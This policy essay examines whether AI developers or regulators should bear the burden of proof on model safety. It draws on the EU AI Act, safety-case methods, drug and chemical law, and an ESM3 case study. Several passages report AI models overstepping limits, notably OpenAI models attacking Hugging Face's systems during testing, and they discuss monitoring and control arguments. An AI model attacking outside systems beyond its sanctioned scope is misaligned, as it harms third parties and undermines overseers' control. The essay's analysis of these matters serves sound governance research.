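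They regard this as a flaw in the Act and point to image models far from the frontier that people have used to make sexualised pictures without consent. They would separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models have extra duties. Lawmakers could still limit those duties by compute, capability or company size without implying that other models are safe. The July 2026 amendments addressed the image example by banning AI systems made for that purpose or sold without reasonable safeguards against it, regardless of the model's compute or distance from the frontier.

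### An example at 2 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose M's developer plans to give it 200 billion parameters and train it on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the main training run will take 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Later fine-tuning will add 0.2 × 10²⁵, for a total of 2.0 × 10²⁵, or twice the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, so it sends forecasts based on smaller versions of M. All the scores below are invented.

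| Test | Forecast for M | Range of the forecast | Best existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | 35% | 28% to 42% | 72% |
| Software engineering | 30% | 20% to 40% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 12% | 5% to 20% | 65% |

The developer has a strong case. Even the top of each range is far below the best existing score, and M's compute is a twenty-fifth of the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The Commission could still ask whether the developer elicited the smaller versions' capabilities well and whether the tests cover the skills most relevant to systemic risk. If the forecast for software engineering were 78% instead of 30%, M would nearly match the frontier in that field, and the outcome would be much harder to predict.

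The developer cannot include M's 100 failures on the dangerous task in this first submission, because it cannot test M before training it. If the developer discovered only after training that M had crossed the threshold, it could include the failures. They would help if frontier models often succeeded at the task, but the comparison across general benchmarks would probably matter more.

Suppose M trains for five months at a constant rate, and the Commission accepts the developer's arguments six months after training began. M passes 10²⁵ operations halfway through training, after two and a half months, so the extra duties apply for three and a half months. If the Commission accepted the arguments in the first two months, the extra duties should never apply.

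Even after the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the developer must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the developer learns that its information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision. For example, if the finished M scored 70% on software engineering instead of the forecast 30%, the developer would almost certainly have to report it.

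Later improvements can have the same effect. The Commission treats all further development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer cannot avoid a new notification by renaming an improved M. This gives some protection against forecasts that prove too low, but it depends on the developer testing the finished model properly and reporting the results.

### The record so far

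The European Commission does not appear to have published a decision on any rebuttal or the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires. That list can leave out trade secrets and other confidential information. In April 2026, the Commission's compliance web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explained how to submit notifications through a secure platform but mentioned neither a decision nor a list.

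The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its announcement covered a panel of 60 independent experts, new complaint tools and a list of more than 180 signatories to a code on labelling AI-generated content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The article mentions no list of models with systemic risk.

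On 29 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, security and outside evaluations, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients. The requests concern compliance with the Act's duties, so they do not show whether any provider has disputed its model's classification.

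The lack of published decisions is only weak evidence that no developer has tried to rebut the presumption. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not its reasons for accepting a rebuttal. A developer could therefore succeed without other developers learning how far behind the frontier its model was.

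## Requiring developers to prove safety

Under the EU procedure, a developer has to prove something only once its model passes a compute threshold, and then mainly that the model is behind the frontier. Some researchers would go further and keep every high-risk model off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators list the risks they care about and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. Developers would then have to show that they stay below those limits. The paper gives 1 in 100,000 as an example for biological weapons but doesn't specify a time period.

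### The argument and its premises

Supporters point to the size of the possible harm. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model could lead to an epidemic, while wrongly holding back a safe one usually delays its benefits by some months. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $4 billion a year. Holding it for three months costs about $1 billion, which is worthwhile if the delay removes a 1% chance of more than $100 billion in harm.

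But a lawmaker can also allow for large harms by adjusting the standard of proof, as the cost-ratio formula does, without moving the burden. The burden matters most when nobody has tested the model. A regulator with the burden then has little evidence to present and the model goes on sale, whereas a developer with the burden has to test it first. The argument is also weaker for harms that a developer could pay for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would accept some risk that OpenAI's training runs disrupt other people's systems if the company could easily pay for the damage and did, but not if the damage could be unlimited.

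Supporters also point out that developers hold the evidence. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which reprints a New York Times investigation. A regulator could not have known about this exchange.

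Developers' access to evidence is a reason to give them the burden of production, but it does not by itself justify ruling against them whenever doubt remains. A regulator with a right to inspect could collect the same records. The same episode also shows the danger of relying on an interested party to assemble the case. The best argument for ruling against developers in cases of doubt is that it gives them a reason to run tests they would otherwise skip, while a regulator can inspect only evidence that already exists. Outsiders can check the test results.

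OpenAI has begun to allow such checks. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its own safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions.

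The third premise is that tests can miss dangers, so a lack of bad results should not be enough for release. Security checks can miss problems too. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October 2026 after tightening its controls. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, according to Jaspreet Singh of Reuters in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

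A sceptic can object that if tests are too weak to rule out danger, as supporters of the rule argue, no developer can meet the burden and the rule amounts to a ban. Some supporters accept that result for the most dangerous systems. Others would lower the standard of proof to what good tests can support, which gives up some of the protection the burden was meant to provide.

Supporters also argue that other hazardous industries already have to prove safety. According to *Affirmative safety*, the designer of a US nuclear reactor must show that core damage is likely to occur less than once in 10,000 years. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, wants AI companies to match the redundant safety systems of nuclear plants and busy airports (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*).

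These precedents are selective. US carmakers certify their own vehicles and need no approval before selling them. Nuclear engineers have decades of failure records for pumps and valves, and they understand how a core melts, but nobody has a comparable account of how a language model comes to have an ability. *Affirmative safety* treats this ignorance as itself a source of risk. It quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the Challenger disaster that when nobody fully understands a danger, one safe flight does not guarantee that the next will be safe. That is a good reason for caution, but developers still lack the evidence that nuclear engineers have.

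### What the proof would consist of

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could set out its proof. The developer describes the system and where it will operate, lists the outcomes it must prevent, and argues that the chance of a catastrophe during a fixed period is below a limit such as 0.1%. The paper compares the possible arguments to reasons to believe that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). The head of a security company may also vouch for the diamond's safety (deference), which for AI would mean relying on the judgement of another, trusted AI system.

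An inability argument is the simplest because it needs no safeguards. It rests on five claims:

1. A model that fails the test tasks could not carry out the dangerous plans they stand for.
2. The model fails those tasks even after fine-tuning on demonstrations of how to do them.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability if the model has it.
4. The model will remain incapable while it is in use, even if people modify it or it learns from experience.
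5. The testers are about as good as real attackers at thinking of harmful plans.

Clymer and colleagues consider the third claim poorly understood. Fine-tuning can fail because the demonstrations are too few or too alike, or because the model would do the task in a way the demonstrations don't show. The fifth claim is difficult to prove because testers will always miss some plans. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety, which a developer can measure by testing the model on easier versions of the task. A model that fails the easier versions is probably far from doing the dangerous one.

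They expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve, since a model able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. This is already happening in cyber security. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level. A developer in that position has to argue that its controls would work.

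A safety case can be long and still wrong. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would look for possible failures. Clymer and colleagues propose using both. Outside experts would write a risk case against the system, and reviewers would hear both sides argue before deciding. Auditors would keep checking after release, and the regulator would withdraw its approval if the safety case no longer held.

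### Defending each assumption

*Declare and Justify* concentrates on the assumptions that connect a test score to a claim of safety. Under this proposal, developers would publish a list of these assumptions with a justification for each, unless publication would itself help attackers, and outside experts would review it. For a model that already exists, the list has at least three entries:

- The evaluators have considered every important way to cause harm with the model.
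- Success at the test tasks is necessary for success at the dangerous one.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

The second assumption is easy to get wrong. For example, a model might fail a test that involves writing a laboratory protocol from scratch but still be able to correct a flawed protocol that an attacker found elsewhere. In that case, failing the test would not show that the model is harmless.

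Claims about future models need seven more assumptions. One is that, as training continues, warning signs will appear early enough for someone to stop it before the dangerous ability emerges. Nobody can currently predict how large the gap between the two will be, or whether there will be one.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to defend the three assumptions about existing models when the threat is human misuse. They see no clear way to defend them for a model that might act on its own, because the model could find routes to harm that people would not think of. Under their proposal, a developer that cannot justify its assumptions would still have to run the tests but could not use the results as proof of safety. Development of high-risk systems would stop unless the assumptions held with "very high probability".

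That is a demanding standard even for three assumptions. If the assumptions are independent and a developer is 90% sure of each, it can be only about 73% sure that all of them hold. To be 95% sure of all three, it would need to be more than 98% sure of each.

### Where M's developer falls short

M's 100 failures are direct evidence for only one of Clymer's five claims, that the model cannot do the task, and they are too few to establish it. If M was not fine-tuned before those trials, they do not count towards the 299 trials without a success that its developer needs.

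More clean trials would not support the other claims. The developer could show that its fine-tuning works by trying it on a model known to have the ability. It also has to explain why an attacker would need M to complete this particular task, show that its testers thought of the plans a real attacker would, and have a plan for retesting M as users find new tools.

M's developer also cannot show a margin of safety, because zero successes is the lowest possible score and does not measure how close M came to succeeding. The developer could measure the margin by testing easier versions of the task. If M fails even when the testers supply a complete plan, the margin is wide. If M succeeds in 60% of those trials, and in 5% of trials with half a plan, one good prompt may be enough for it to complete the dangerous task.

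The developer could make a control argument, which relies on its safeguards rather than on claims about capability. The European Commission doesn't accept mitigations as grounds for removing a model's classification, but a regulator could accept this argument under a law whose test was whether a release is safe. M's developer would then have to show that attackers cannot get past the filters and that nobody can steal the weights.

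### Laws that already require proof first

US drug law places almost the entire burden of proof on the applicant. Under section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the government must refuse to approve a new drug if the tests show that it is unsafe or "do not show that such drug is safe". It must also refuse if the applicant did not carry out adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods. An application therefore fails if its safety results are inconclusive, or if they are favorable but come from inadequate tests.

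Under the 1938 US drug law, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 and 1961, an agency reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Congress changed the default in 1962, and companies must now wait for approval.

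A US proposal for AI contains the older kind of default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on the proposal, explains that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The comment concludes that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed.

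Drug regulators also have an advantage over AI regulators. A drug's common side effects appear in trials on a few thousand patients, and doctors report rarer ones after approval, but nobody can run a trial in which real terrorists try to use a model.

The EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, is less strict than the heading of its Article 5, "No data, no market", suggests. The article forbids companies to make or sell a chemical that needs registration until they have registered it. Registration generally applies from one tonne a year, and from ten tonnes the company must also assess the chemical's safety. But under Article 20, the European Chemicals Agency initially checks only whether the file is complete, not the quality of the data. It later examines only some of the files in depth.

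For most chemicals, REACH gives companies a burden of production. Authorities that want to restrict a chemical generally have to show an unacceptable risk. The burden of persuasion moves to the company only for listed substances of very high concern, such as some carcinogens. The company must then show that it controls the risk adequately or, failing that, that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. A similar AI law might require most developers to supply only a test report, which M's developer could do today, and require full proof of safety only for models with warning signs.

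California legislators moved away from placing the burden of proof on developers while drafting SB 1047. Clymer and colleagues, writing a month after the bill was introduced in February 2024, quote its requirement for a "positive safety determination" that excludes hazardous capabilities. A developer that could make this determination was exempt from most of the bill's duties. To make it, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, allowing for a safety margin and for changes people might make after training. The developer made the judgement itself and certified it to a new state agency under penalty of perjury.

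By May the bill called this a "limited duty exemption" and required "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked such a capability. Legislators then dropped the exemption and applied the reasonable-assurance standard to each developer's safety plan. In August they replaced that standard with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The change affected who would lose in a case like M's. Under the May version, the developer needed positive grounds to say that M lacked the capability, and 100 failures would probably not have been enough. The reasonable care standard tests conduct instead. The state's attorney general would normally have to prove that the developer had been careless, and a developer can be careful and still release a dangerous model. The governor's veto that September was mainly about how the bill selected models, so it is weak evidence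 about the merits of either standard.

China has the most exact rules. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, set minimum sample sizes and pass rates for the assessment, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Providers could run the tests themselves or hire someone else to. The last column of the table shows how often a service whose true pass rate is exactly at the limit would pass.

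| What the 2024 document tested | Minimum sample | Required result | Chance of passing exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to test questions | 1,000 | At least 90% safe | 53% |
| Refusal of questions the service should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 57% |
| Refusal of harmless questions | 300 | At most 5% refused | 57% |

The limit on refusing harmless questions is useful because it stops a provider from passing by refusing everything. But the pass rates apply to observed results, with no allowance for chance. If a similar rule required at least 100 trials and a success rate below 1%, M would pass immediately. The tests also cover what a service says, including whether its answers are politically acceptable, and were not designed to find dangerous capabilities.

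### OpenAI's statement on training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, comes close to placing the burden of proof on developers. It says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

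The guidelines cover how a company trains a model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond.
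3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review both documents. Any one of them can stop the run.
4. During the run, training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time.

Inside the company, this gives the training team the burden of persuasion, since it has to satisfy every reviewer. The dissent resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues propose, but they wanted outsiders to write it. Here the dissent's author, the reviewers and the training team all work for a company that gains from continuing. The guidelines do give auditors and an internal oversight body access to the case, and they require public disclosure after serious incidents.

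Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be far better than existing practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who argues that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks it should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems, and that if this guarantee is hard to give, that is OpenAI's problem.

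By 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases. These measures remain voluntary, and OpenAI's leaders can change them.

### Objections

Critics object that nobody can prove a model safe. That is true if proof means certainty, but drug companies do not provide certainty either. The objection is stronger when the limit on risk is very low. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and if the risk is that a release leads to a biological attack, each trial would have to be a whole release. The developer has to rely on argument instead, and the methods for judging such arguments, known as safety cases, are new. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discussed what still had to happen before safety cases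 could substantially inform decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) still called the debate about them "nascent". The UK's AISI is working on "sketches" of safety cases, which could become parts of complete ones.

Requiring developers to prove safety is therefore workable now for models that fall far short of the capability in question, and for duties that developers can meet while they continue to sell the model. Requiring that proof before the most capable models are released would mean either accepting a modest standard of proof or delaying releases for a long time.

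Another objection is that the burden protects large companies. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating laboratories that can afford "armies of lawyers" lets them write the rules and shut others out. He was responding to proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. If a safety case costs $5 million, it adds 5% to the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.5% to that of a $1 billion model.

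Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small models and sharing the cost of evidence. Under REACH, companies that register the same chemical must share the results of tests on vertebrate animals. AI regulators could similarly provide test tasks, along with models known to be dangerous for checking whether a test works. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would hold this power. That is a reason to require written standards and allow appeals to a court.

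The burden may also put careful developers at a disadvantage. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's tighter security caused "significant costs and delays", and that its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A company that waits for proof loses time to competitors that don't wait, though none of this shows that Google was careless.

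This objection is strongest against voluntary proof, which is one reason some developers now ask for a law. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national requirements based on capability. According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei wants a law that would stop companies from training or deploying more capable systems until they meet matching safety standards. He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successor.

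A national law would not slow developers abroad. Amodei estimates that US laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. One pause of 60 to 90 days would use up a sixth to a half of that lead if Chinese developers did not pause too. A government could refuse to let foreign companies sell unproven models in its own market, as it does with drugs, but that would not stop an attacker from using such a model abroad or downloading its published weights.

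## Requiring regulators to prove danger

The opposite rule lets a developer release any model unless a regulator can show it is dangerous. Model M could go on sale immediately, because nobody has seen it perform the dangerous task. Most consumer goods reach the market this way, and supporters of the rule see no reason to treat AI differently.

### The case for the rule

People can normally write and publish software without asking permission, and a government that wants to stop them should have to justify it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They include estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI among these beliefs, because forecasters have no past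 cases or accepted theory to base them on.

This argument is weaker when evaluators can test the capability, as they can with M's. Liberty is also a weaker defence when a release endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

Supporters also worry that regulators would act on speculation. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model for spam and fake news. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI chose this delay itself, but a regulator that could act on similar fears might impose many more delays.

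Requiring a regulator to prove danger makes it harder for a large company to obtain a rule that mainly hinders its rivals, because the regulator must publish reasons that a court can check. This protects only partly against regulatory capture, because the largest developers hold most of the evidence and can choose what to share, and a regulator that is too close to them can decline to investigate.

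### Access, staff and time

The main objection is that regulators are badly placed to prove anything about a model they don't control. If M's true success rate were twice the trigger, the regulator would have only a 14% chance of proving its case with 100 trials, and an 80% chance with about 900. Those 900 trials would cost only about $9,000 at the roughly $10 that AISI paid for an average cyber run, but the regulator cannot run them if the developer refuses access.

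Regulators are also short of specialists. Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that the work takes expertise and time (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

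If a regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, the developer benefits from delay, because the model stays on sale while the regulator collects evidence. By the time the regulator has proved its case, the developer may have replaced the model or published its weights.

### Benzene and asbestos in US law

The Administrative Procedure Act by default places the burden of proof on the "proponent of a rule or order". The proponent is the agency when it wants to restrict a product, and the company when it applies for a licence. Congress could therefore move the burden just by choosing between a law that restricts dangerous models and one that licenses safe ones. But the clause covers only formal hearings. Agencies instead make most rules by publishing a draft and inviting comments, and courts then check whether the evidence supports the result.

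The U.S. Supreme Court drew on this default in the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency had little direct evidence of harm at 10 parts per million, but it reasoned that nobody had shown that any level of exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so it set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

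Five justices rejected the new limit, though for different reasons. Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. Congress had sometimes made companies prove that a substance was safe, but it had not done so in this statute.

This burden is lighter than it sounds because the agency has to prove that a risk is significant, not that harm is likely. Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, but not a one-in-a-billion chance. He also let OSHA make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. By analogy, an AI regulator might only have to show that a model probably created a one-in-a-thousand risk of an attack. It would not have to show that the model would probably lead to one.

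Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA later produced the missing risk assessment and imposed the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court accepted that asbestos was dangerous but overturned most of a ban on asbestos products that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had worked on for ten years. The 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling the risk, and the court found that the agency had not properly compared the ban with milder measures. The court also thought parts of the ban were far too expensive for the lives they would save, noting that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people over 13 years as the bans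 on asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings would save.

The EPA did not use this power to ban another existing chemical for the next 25 years. In 2016, Congress amended the law to remove the "least burdensome" requirement and set deadlines for evaluating chemicals. The EPA must now ignore cost when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and it considers cost only when it chooses restrictions.

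Another 2016 change, especially relevant to AI, lets the EPA order tests when it needs them to evaluate a chemical's risk. Under the old law, the EPA generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, or that people were widely exposed to it, before requiring a company to test it. The agency often needed the test results to show this. It still has to prove unreasonable risk before it restricts an existing chemical, but it can now make the company produce much of the evidence. In March 2024, the EPA banned chrysotile asbestos, the only form of asbestos that US companies still imported.

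### Precaution without proof of harm in EU law

EU courts let regulators act on less certain evidence. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), the court upheld a ban in 2002 on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. EU governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect humans. The EU's own scientific advisers had concluded that the evidence did not show an immediate risk to public health.

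The court held that authorities cannot base a precautionary measure on a "purely hypothetical" risk. They need independent experts to assess the risk scientifically, as thoroughly as circumstances allow. But they don't have to wait until the risk is certain or people have become ill. They can also depart from their advisers' conclusions if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court found that the governments had enough evidence, and it upheld the ban.

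Under this standard, a regulator could not restrict M merely because 100 failures are consistent with a 1% success rate. No small test can rule out a low success rate. The regulator would have a better case if M completed an easier version of the task in 60% of trials and independent experts explained how an attacker could carry out the remaining steps.

### Designation below the compute threshold

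The EU AI Act places a burden like this on the Commission for models below the compute threshold, to which no presumption applies. Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate such a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the Act's list of criteria, covers the number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. It also contains a presumption that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. The annex sets no minimum scores and does not specify how much weight each criterion carries.

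If M had used 5 × 10²⁴ operations, its 100 failures would not help the Commission, which would have to rely on M's other test results or on how widely businesses used M.

The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons. So although the Commission has to justify the original designation, the provider has to justify reopening it.

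### ESM3 as a test case

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Hayes, Rao and colleagues used ESM3 to create a fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein (*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, 2024).

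*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (May 2026) argues that the EU should regulate ESM3 and that the Commission could designate it as a model with systemic risk. The paper accepts that the EU AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 now. To designate it, the Commission would have to show that ESM3 is a general-purpose model and that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

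The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The paper claims that even the smallest ESM3 model passes the compute test, with 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, but Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the largest model. They report that training the original small model on 75 billion tokens took 6.72 × 10²⁰ operations. The open version has the same number of parameters and used four times as many tokens, so it took about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations.

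| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 open | 1.4 billion | 300 billion | about 2.7 × 10²¹ | Anyone can download it |
| ESM3 medium | 7 billion | 560 billion | about 2.4 × 10²² | Through the developer's servers |
| ESM3 large | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Through the developer's servers |

The figure for the medium model is an estimate based on six operations per parameter per token. Only the large model used more than 10²³ operations. The paper concentrates on the open model because it is the easiest for an attacker to obtain, but that model used about one four-hundredth of the compute the paper attributes to it.

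None of the three models generates human language, and the guidelines list models of physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose. The paper replies that the guidelines are not binding and that the Act never defines "significant generality". One of the Act's recitals suggests that a model is general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data without human labels. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. These arguments are reasonable, but the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose, and its mention of biological sequences could refer to chatbots that can also read DNA.

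The evidence of danger is thinner. The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps and rates four of them as ones ESM3 could make easier. Small improvements can matter because they add up. If an attacker had a 50% chance of success at each of four steps and a model raised each to 60%, the chance of completing all four would rise from about 6% to 13%. But the paper describes its ratings as subjective and has no experiments to support them.

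The paper also says the core functions are the same in all three sizes, but Hayes and colleagues found that larger models solved harder design problems. Hugging Face's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says the developer removed data on viruses, and on some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents, before training the open model. An attacker could try to restore the missing knowledge with further training, but somebody would have to test how well that works.

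The case for designation therefore combines the compute and abilities of the large model with the availability of the small one. The Commission would struggle to defend designating either model on this evidence. It would have good reason to investigate ESM3, but its powers to demand information and evaluate models also apply only to general-purpose models. If ESM3 falls outside that category, the Commission cannot use those powers to check whether excluding it was a mistake.

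### Tests that would persuade policymakers

Regulators who must prove danger need tests that can prove it. In 2024, Luca Righetti pointed out that most tests of biological knowledge can't do this. A model that answers difficult virology questions may still be unable to guide a beginner through the laboratory work. When a model passes a test, developers write a harder one, so a dangerous model could arrive before anyone has a test that would convince a sceptic.

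Righetti proposed starting from a result that would justify even very costly measures, such as a pause in development. His example is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor, and the other half would have only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months. They would have to find a method, buy equipment and get past suppliers' identity checks themselves.

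*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contrasts this approach with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's proposal that developers provide evidence of safety. It also quotes the AISI's warning that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. This limitation matters less for Righetti's trial, because a regulator would use it to demonstrate danger, and success in the trial is stronger evidence of danger than failure is of safety.

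A convincing trial would still be slow and expensive. With 150 participants, the payments alone would come to $7.5 million. The 2025 laboratory trial was more modest, and it could not rule out that AI doubled novices' chances. If regulators had to prove danger, that result would mean no restrictions.

Policymakers would also have to agree beforehand what counts as proof. Righetti leaves open whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough or whether the threshold should be 50%. If the groups with and without AI both did well, the trial would reveal a serious danger but would not show that AI had added to it. A test strong enough to persuade nearly everyone will miss some dangerous models, so it is better suited to triggering a pause in development than a duty to report.

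### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Researchers disagree about how much evidence regulators should need. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks, because developers choose what to disclose and researchers find familiar harms easier to study than new ones. The paper compares calls for more evidence on AI with the way tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used scientific doubt to delay regulation.

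Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that regulation should be based on evidence. But they also want governments to help produce that evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring more transparency, monitoring harms after release and protecting independent researchers from legal threats.

The two papers largely agree on what to do first. Casper and his co-authors propose 15 regulatory goals meant to help governments identify and study risks. The disagreement matters more for restrictions on release, because the harm may occur before regulators can prove the danger. Requiring regulators to prove danger before they can demand information would be circular, as it was for chemical testing before 2016, because they may need that information for the proof. The comparison with tobacco shows that companies can abuse a demand for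 evidence, but it does not show that the evidence on AI is already as strong as the evidence on smoking was.

### Powers to demand information and run tests

A regulator can meet the burden of proof more easily if it can get evidence without first having to prove anything. It needs access to the developer's records and to a version of the model without safety training, and the power to order new tests at the developer's expense.

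The Commission gained some of these powers on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists requests for documents, access to models for evaluation, and orders to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance with the Act. It can also investigate the risks of models already classified as having systemic risk. The Commission bears the burden of proof when it designates a model below the compute threshold, but the Act is less clear about whether it can evaluate the model to make that decision.

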